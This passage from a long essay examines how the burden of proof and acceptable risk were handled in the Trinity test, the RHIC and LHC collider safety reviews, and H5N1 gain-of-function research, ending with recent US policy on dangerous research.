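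Bridgman and Bethe were partly talking about different things. Bethe had worked through the physics and was sure of the answer, while Bridgman thought the scientists owed other people an argument they could examine. Unlike the NASA officials who left Thiokol's engineers to prove that a seal would fail, the scientists at Trinity had taken on the burden of proof, but they had met it only to their own satisfaction.

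### Three chances in a million

Compton seems to have set a figure for how safe the test had to be, the kind of threshold Rudner asked about, but published accounts of the figure differ.

The figure first appeared in 1959, in a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who said she had interviewed Compton. According to the passage Yiu quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less. Horgan also cites Buck's article but gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure of slightly less than three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presenting it as a probability the scientists had actually calculated.

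Bethe replied in the same journal that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote that there had never been any such probability, because "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

There are other reasons to distrust the figure. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it isn't clear how much of the interview took place. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Someone who meant that literally would not have accepted three chances in a million. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in the memoir that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger.

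Bethe's wording also varied. After the war, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. He was more definite later, perhaps because the new measurements had confirmed the theory or because he was tired of the question.

He was right that nitrogen doesn't ignite at random, once in every few hundred thousand explosions. Either the bomb could ignite the air or it couldn't. But people who don't know which is true can still ask how likely their calculation is to be wrong. A limit of three in a million makes sense only as a limit on the chance of such an error, and nobody seems to have calculated that chance.

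The figure is still worth examining as a standard of proof, whether or not Compton set it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945:

2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths

With Horgan's version, one in three million, the figure would be about 770.

For each person, a three-in-a-million chance of death is three times HSE's yearly boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, but far below the level HSE considers unacceptable for the public. The total number of expected deaths also looks small beside the war's toll of about 60 million people in roughly six years, or some 27,000 a day. If we count only expected deaths and ignore the people the bomb killed, ending the war one day sooner could have justified the limit.

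Many people will find that absurd. Like the earlier calculations about extinction, the expected death toll averages two very different outcomes and leaves out future generations. People who think human extinction is much worse than 2.3 billion separate deaths would want a far stricter limit than three in a million.

### The danger that did occur

On the night before Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves. The air did not ignite, but radioactive dust fell on ranches to the northeast whose owners did not know the army was testing a bomb.

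*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes the preparations using the records of Los Alamos, where Carr works as a historian. In a rehearsal in May 1945, the scientists blew up about 100 tons of TNT mixed with radioactive material to see where the material would go, and nearly all of it rose high into the air. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that nobody outside the area under the project's control would "be measurably exposed". Trinity was more than 200 times as powerful as the rehearsal, and people outside that area were measurably exposed.

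The scientists did plan for the possibility. In case of an evacuation, they had 144 soldiers, 140 vehicles and two false press releases ready. One release described an explosion at an ammunition dump, and the other added poison gas. The project's doctors set a radiation exposure limit of 75 roentgens over two weeks. American nuclear workers are now allowed about 5 in a year.

The timetable made the danger harder to control. Groves ordered the test for July 16 so that President Truman would know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany. It was due at 4 a.m., when few people would be awake to see it, but a storm came in. Rain would have brought the fallout down in concentrated patches, so the leaders waited until 5:29, accepting that more people might see the flash. They went ahead even though the forecaster had called the conditions "possible but not ideal" and the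 wind had been unpredictable for days.

Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the bomb, above the evacuation threshold of 15. Nobody ordered an evacuation, because the project's staff believed the areas with high readings were uninhabited. The next day they discovered that a couple named Ratliff and their young grandson were living about a mile from the canyon. Two doctors visited and decided not to move them for the time being. It had rained again that night, and the doctors suspected fallout had washed into the family's drinking water.

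One of the doctors, Louis Hempelmann, estimated that the family received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks, about ten times what a nuclear worker may now receive in a year. The Ratliffs' dogs developed raw, bleeding feet and skin problems. Newspapers meanwhile carried the army's story that an ammunition store had exploded without injuring anyone. The public learned the truth only after the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

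Carr finds it "both impressive and fortunate" that the test went as safely as it did, given how little people then knew about radiation. The estimated dose was below the doctors' limit, and nobody had obvious injuries. Hempelmann said decades later, "We were just damn lucky." In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute concluded that the doses were too uncertain for a firm estimate of how many cancers the fallout had caused.

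The army had some lower-risk alternatives. It could have moved the ranch families for a few days under the cover story it had already written, though it would first have had to find them all. It could also have waited for steadier winds. Planners had considered other sites, including an island off California, but chose New Mexico largely because it was near Los Alamos and the army already had the land. Each alternative would have taken more time or made the test harder to keep secret, and the ranchers had no chance to say whether they thought the lower risk justified that.

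The scientists judged the risk of ignition by its worst case, although it threatened them and their families as much as anyone. But the safety plan for the fallout, which mostly threatened strangers, depended on a map of ranches that left out the Ratliffs.

### After Germany's defeat

According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer had decided to press on despite Teller's question because they feared that Germany was working on a bomb too. That was a strong reason, because if Germany was going to build one anyway, American restraint would not have removed the danger of ignition and might have let Hitler get the bomb first. The Germans had not settled the question either. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty.

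By July 1945 this reason was gone. Germany had surrendered in May, hours before the rehearsal with TNT. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined because he feared a German bomb. He had already left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer seriously trying to build one.

Rotblat's colleagues could answer that the bomb now had another purpose, because Japan was still fighting and people were dying every day in Asia and the Pacific. But a new purpose can justify the same risk only if it is important enough by itself. Someone who would accept a small chance of catastrophe to prevent a Nazi victory might not accept the same chance to shorten a war that the Allies were already winning.

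This probably made little difference in the case of atmospheric ignition. Given what the physicists knew, the chance was so small that ending the war would have been reason enough to accept it. Canceling Trinity would not have removed the danger either, because the army also had a uranium bomb, which it dropped on Hiroshima without a full-scale test.

The change of purpose mattered more for fallout. In a race with Germany, a week's delay might have been disastrous, but Japan was not close to having a bomb, and the uranium bomb did not depend on the test. Waiting for better weather would have left Truman without news at Potsdam and might have delayed the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. Those were real drawbacks, but much less serious than losing a race to Hitler, so Groves needed a better reason for refusing to wait in July 1945 than he would have needed a year earlier.

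## Particle colliders: how strong the proof must be

In 1999 physicists again had to ask whether an experiment could destroy the world, and this time they published their reasoning before it began. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make something called a strangelet. The question came up again in 2008, when the European laboratory CERN was finishing the far more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

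People feared three events:

- A strangelet, a lump of matter containing an unusual type of quark, might convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth.
- A microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and swallow it.
- In vacuum decay, empty space would collapse into a more stable state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review these dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collisions would have to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps would need a negative charge, because nuclei repel positive ones. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. But *Agencies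 and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that the danger depends on the exact properties of strangelets, which are very uncertain.

### Collisions in nature

The main safety argument relies on observation as well as theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has thus survived the equivalent of running the whole LHC program about 100,000 times.

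The argument is strongest for vacuum decay, since a collapse that began anywhere within reach would already have destroyed us. Jaffe and colleagues counted about 10^47 suitable collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance that one of them triggers vacuum decay is below roughly

2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

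Gold nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays, which raises the limit to 2 × 10^−26, but that is still extremely small.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap for strangelets and black holes. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving forward at high speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could do any damage. A fast black hole without an electric charge would pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one might stay inside it.

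Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that resemble a collider's more closely. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide nearly head-on in space. If these collisions made slow strangelets, the strangelets would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and the stars would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. But Jaffe and colleagues noted that this argument has a loophole too, because a strangelet that decayed quickly might disappear before it reached a star and still last long enough to do harm inside a laboratory.

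*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addressed the gap for black holes. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly by emitting Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that the black holes would not evaporate. Electrically charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so both would already contain many of them. Uncharged ones would escape from the Earth and the Sun, but not from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense dead stars.

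The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity unusually strong at short distances. Giddings and Mangano split the possibilities according to the distance at which ordinary gravity takes over:

- If it is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a meter), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter during the life of the solar system.
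- If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Where the two physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later made a similar analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

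### How small a risk is small enough?

The RHIC physicists also published upper limits on the probability of a strangelet disaster. An upper limit is not an estimate. It means that the evidence rules out any larger risk, and the true risk may well be zero. But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to accept a risk of that size. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the limits by a world population of six billion:

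| Limit for ten years of RHIC | Probability | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The last limit is looser than the three chances in a million attributed to Compton before Trinity. Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1994) suspect in *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?* that this figure was a garbled "one in a million".

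De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Kent replied that people who dislike large disasters should think a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Nobody would have let Brookhaven run RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public.

The physicists had also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their limit was 2 × 10^−9 per year, and at that rate RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years. The chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. They removed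 the phrase after Kent objected. Their revised review doesn't specify an acceptable risk and relies mainly on theoretical arguments that the disaster can't happen.

Kent proposed much stricter limits. British guidelines for nuclear waste required the yearly risk of certain accidents, which might kill about five people, to be below one in a million. Scaling this to the whole population gives

1/1,000,000 × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−15 per year

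Dar and colleagues' main limit is about two million times higher. Kent then counted future generations too. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would mean the loss of about 10^17 lives, and the acceptable risk would fall to 10^−22 per year. He admitted that this step was controversial.

Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent did not see why one danger should excuse another that people can easily avoid. The owners of a factory that kills 10,000 people a year can't defend it by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

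A more serious objection is that Kent's limits ignore what the experiment is for. The American legal scholar Richard Posner argued in a 2004 book for weighing costs against benefits even when the possible cost is a global catastrophe. For a collider, this means pricing the expected loss in money, as HSE does for an explosion, and comparing it with the value of the research. As an illustration, suppose that each of six billion lives is worth $1 million, which makes $6,000 trillion in total:

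- at a yearly risk of 2 × 10^−9, the expected loss is $12 million a year
- at a yearly risk of 1 in a million, it is $6 billion a year

The $12 million figure comes from the main limit of Dar and colleagues, and the $6 billion figure from the most cautious limit of Jaffe and colleagues. Basic physics might be worth $12 million a year, but it would be much harder to show that one collider is worth $6 billion a year. Whether the risk is justified therefore depends on which limit people use and what price they put on humanity. Kent accepted that benefits could matter, including the small chance that the research would someday save many lives. But he pointed out that officials had called the risk negligible, and a large benefit can make a risk worth taking but can't make it negligible.

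### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these limits assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small probabilities, this assumption matters more than the number itself. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

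A safety report gives only P(*X* if *A*), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. In their illustrative example, a report puts this at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the reported number even smaller would hardly reduce the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10^−40. If there is even a one in a billion chance of an error somewhere in the physics, most of the remaining risk comes from that error.

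Ord and colleagues collected evidence that such errors are common. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though they know lives depend on it. Physicists may be more careful with arithmetic than people in medicine, but probably not thousands of times more careful. The argument by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 0.3%.

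Sometimes the calculations are right, but the model or the theory is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had not realized that the lithium-7 in the bomb would add to the explosion. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

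The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, all observers would be on planets that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from colliders below 10^−12 per year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on the uncorrected argument.

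The weakest part of the formula is P(*X* if not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what it is. They calculated that for the LHC it would have to be below 0.15% if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. They thought nobody could assume such a low figure without a further argument.

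Defenders of the colliders can answer that a mistake in a safety proof does not make the world more dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about the loopholes in the cosmic-ray limits. Even if all those limits failed, a disaster would still need several unlikely things to be true. Someone who therefore puts the chance of disaster given a flawed proof at one in a billion, instead of 1 in 1,000, can conclude that the possible flaw adds almost nothing to the total in the example. The formula shows that a reported risk of one in a billion isn't enough by itself, not that the colliders were dangerous. Whoever relies on that figure also needs to justify a low probability of disaster if the report is wrong.

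Another worry is that the reasoning could forbid anything. If tiny probabilities count, people can block any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection under the name "Pascal's mugging". Nobody can completely rule out, for example, that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two dangers cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how a pencil would end the world. It helps less with new physics, where an inventive theorist can often think of some mechanism, and people then have to judge how plausible it is.

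The formula also implies that adding independent arguments would strengthen a safety case. The LHC's safety case has three: black holes should evaporate, they should keep an electric charge that would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun, and dense stars have survived. The chance that all three are wrong is much smaller than the chance that any given one is, but they might fail together. The first two depend on closely related physics, and Kent warned that a mistake in basic theory could also undermine a limit based on astronomy.

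### Who reviewed the evidence

The reviewers were excellent physicists, but most of them had ties to the experiments. Brookhaven chose its own reviewers. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked in CERN's theory division, and CERN was planning similar experiments. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review of the LHC, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. One of them, Mangano, helped review a case that relied heavily on his own paper.

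Few people outside the field could have checked the physics, and the reviewers would have died in a disaster along with everyone else. But they had reasons to want the experiments to go ahead, and people who expect a certain answer are more likely to find it. That doesn't mean their conclusions were wrong. As Kent understood it, the American government had authorized RHIC partly based on the first version of the Brookhaven review. He knew of no attempt to get new approval after the review was revised, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version.

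The argument that colliders would not create dangerous black holes also changed. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues dismissed the risk because gravity in the collisions would be far too weak, and they called anything close to the necessary strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. By 2008 theories with extra dimensions had made black holes at the LHC a serious possibility. The safety case now relied on the expectation that they would evaporate and on the survival of dense stars struck by cosmic rays. One could see this as normal scientific correction, since the later argument was much more thorough, but a critic could say that the physicists had kept their conclusion and replaced the argument for it.

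Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he had also called for a devil's advocate to look for flaws. Ord and colleagues similarly recommended two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try to show that it is real. These proposals would cost little compared with a collider. They might delay an experiment, but physicists could still make the same discoveries a year later.

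In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit that sought to stop the LHC. The court ruled that it lacked subject-matter jurisdiction, the power to hear that kind of case, so it never decided whether the safety argument was good enough. Even if it had heard the case, the plaintiffs, like the engineers at Thiokol, would normally have had to show that the machine was dangerous, while the people who understood it best were on the other side.

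## Engineered flu viruses: the duty to look for safer methods

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in Rotterdam had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, reported that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin had similar findings. Natural H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

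Both laboratories were looking for genetic markers that would warn health officials if a wild strain was becoming better at spreading among mammals. Supporters also hoped the work would help with vaccines. But an escaped virus might start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent, and an American advisory board feared somebody could use the published details to make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months.

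Critics of the particle colliders mostly asked whether the danger was real. Nobody doubted that a flu pandemic could kill millions of people, so much of the argument about H5N1 was over how likely the virus was to escape and whether scientists could get the same benefits more safely.

### The same question or the same benefit

In August 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg included in their verdict ten rules for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The second rule says that an experiment should yield results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied this rule to flu research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The Code protects people who take part in an experiment, and Lipsitch and Galvani thought its principles should apply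 even more strongly to research that endangers the public, whose consent nobody has sought.

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), already had a narrower version of the rule. Its 2013 framework allowed funding for this kind of H5N1 research only if no feasible, less risky method could address "the same scientific question". Lipsitch and Galvani asked instead whether a safer method could provide the same public health benefit.

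The choice of wording can decide the case. If the question is whether H5N1 can change so that it spreads through the air between ferrets, the only conclusive way to answer it is to make such a virus. But if the aim is to have fewer people die of flu, there are many other ways to pursue it. Lipsitch and Galvani listed several:

- computer models of flu proteins and of how drugs bind to them
- laboratory studies of single proteins, or of viruses that can't reproduce
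- comparisons of the genes of human and bird flu viruses
- experiments with seasonal flu strains, to which people already have some immunity
- vaccines that would work against many strains, and faster ways to manufacture vaccines

They argued that these methods were usually cheaper as well as safer, so scientists could study many more variants of the virus for the same money.

They also thought that the dangerous experiments were less useful than their supporters claimed. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of worrying mutations from one strain can be misleading when applied to another. Health officials would also have had trouble using such a list in time. Between 2008 and 2013, a major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 genetic sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. With another bird flu,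 H7N9, scientists already had stronger warning signs than a list of mutations could provide, yet most of China's live bird markets stayed open.

Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that scientists would eventually need to study whole viruses to understand fully how flu spreads between people, but they expected the safer methods to do more for public health than the dangerous experiments would.

### From one infection to a pandemic

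Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three factors to estimate how many people this research could be expected to kill.

1. **Infection.** American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-strictest of four levels, had reported 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
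2. **Spread.** Various models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.
3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected.

At the lower end, the chance of a pandemic is 0.2% × 5%, or 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, and the expected harm is

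1/10,000 × (24% × 7,000,000,000 × 1%) ≈ 1,700 deaths

They rounded this to 2,000. Their paper lists the death toll of the mildest pandemic as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since these inputs give about 17 million. For the upper estimate, they multiplied a chance of about 1 in 1,000 by 1.4 billion deaths, which gives 1.4 million expected deaths for each year of work in one laboratory.

The risk appeared higher in another set of records. Workers at the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had caught 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1 for every 100 years of full-time work. From that rate, Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated an expected toll of between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths for each year of full-time work.

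They called these calculations illustrative and explained why the estimate might be too high or too low. The laboratories that did this work might be safer than average, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But countries with laxer rules might take up the research, and the estimate left out deliberate theft and misuse.

### Once in 33 billion years

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published a very different estimate for his own laboratory. He pointed out that none of the four American infections involved a virus. If there had been fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 person-years, he reasoned, the yearly chance for each worker was below 1 in 70,000. He then reduced this figure for each of his safety measures:

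- a tenfold reduction for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs
- a 65% reduction because all the staff were vaccinated against H5N1
- an 80% reduction because anyone exposed to the virus would take antiviral drugs

For the ten people with access to the laboratory, this came to less than one infection in a million years. He also thought an infection was very unlikely to spread. He started from the same 5% to 60% chance of spread as his critics, then divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus spread less easily than pandemic flu.

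| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a laboratory infection | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Yearly chance of both | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

The results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of infection accounts for a factor of 2,000 and the chance of spread for 20,000. Fouchier also doubted the predicted death toll, because doctors miss many mild cases of H5N1, which makes the virus look deadlier than it is.

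His starting point was weaker than it looked. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that when nobody has observed an event, its true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. Here that is

3/2,044 ≈ 0.15% per laboratory-year

This is not much lower than the 0.2% they had used, so the absence of viral infections in the American records proved little. They added that people had accidentally caught infections in or from high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

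Some of Fouchier's other reductions could fail together, like the three safety valves in the factory. A worker who doesn't notice she has been exposed won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Without those two measures, his estimate changes from once in 33 billion years to about once in 66 million years. That is still reassuring, but it depends on his tenfold reduction for containment and training, which he admitted was an assumption.

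Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed safety cases applies here too. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right and assigns the remaining 0.1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. The expected harm is then about a thousandth of that estimate, or between 2 and 1,400 deaths per laboratory-year, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that Fouchier is wrong.

NIH later paid a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000. Since this covers the whole country, it is more optimistic than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but it is still far higher than Fouchier's estimate.

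### What only the experiment could show

Before 2011, some flu experts doubted that H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, argued that the experiments provided "unequivocal evidence" that the virus could spread between mammals, and that people could use this knowledge to prepare. A computer model or a study of single proteins could not have proved this. A writer on the blog virology.ws argued instead that the experiments' real value was in explaining how flu becomes able to spread through the air, and that focusing on the promised health benefits was a mistake.

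Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that only the experiment could have proved that such a virus was possible, but they questioned the value of that proof. It didn't show that H5N1 could spread between people, because ferrets are only a model. Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations. So even if no safer method could answer the question, the answer might not have justified the danger.

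Supporters also compared the risk of the research with the risk from nature. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIAID, wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to occur in nature. Wain-Hobson (2026) quotes and criticizes that passage in *The Fauci factor*. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about once every 30 years.

This resembles the asteroid test for colliders, which Kent rejected because a natural danger doesn't excuse an avoidable one. But a collider does nothing about asteroids, while flu research might prevent a natural pandemic. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would break even by reducing the chance of a natural pandemic by 0.3%:

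1/10,000 ÷ 1/30 = 0.3%

With a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have to reduce that chance by 3%. A successful research program might be able to achieve either figure.

Safer research might reduce the chance of a pandemic by just as much as the dangerous research. If it did so for the same money, the dangerous research would add danger without any extra benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore wanted funders to compare two whole research budgets, one with the dangerous experiments and one that spent the same money on other work.

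Earlier in 2014, Casadevall and colleagues had argued that flu research was not zero-sum, because public concern about pandemics might bring in extra money for several kinds of study. If they were right, the dangerous experiments would not take money from the safer ones. But supporters of the dangerous experiments would still have to show that these added enough to what safer methods could achieve to justify the risk.

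### The duty in American policy

The U.S. government stopped new funding in 2014 for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that about 18 NIH projects might fall under this pause. The government then began a long review, which included Gryphon's study. Ritterson and Casagrande say in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that the review ended when the White House released guidance on how agencies should oversee such research.

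A broader policy from 2024 was due to replace that guidance on May 6, 2025. But that month President Trump signed an executive order calling for stricter rules, and NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already prepared to follow those instructions. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous, but by September the government had missed the order's deadlines for new rules and issued none, Reason (2025) reported.

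The U.S. government issued the new rules in July 2026, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Research that only might fall into this category can still get funding, but first the scientist and a committee at their institution must assess its risks and benefits, and then an independent body must review it. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

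The policy has no test of alternatives like the one in the 2013 framework. Banned research hardly needs one, because scientists who want federal money have to find another method or give up. Applicants whose research might be dangerous have to submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays out of the banned category. This makes them look for a safer version of their own experiment, but the policy does not explicitly require anyone to consider whether a completely different approach would bring the same health benefits.

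The policy also sets a probability threshold. An experiment counts as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect a dangerous result with "a non-trivial likelihood", so an experiment whose dangerous result is possible but highly unlikely does not get the special review, however many people that result could kill. The ban covers only federally funded research, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

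Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of the research, welcomed the policy and wrote in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it would have prohibited the original H5N1 experiments. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. If this research helps people prepare for pandemics, banning it creates a risk of its own, as Sunstein would point out.

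The government has until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body, and agencies have until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. The projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain on hold until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should let the public see how often it advises against a project.

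### What makes a search genuine

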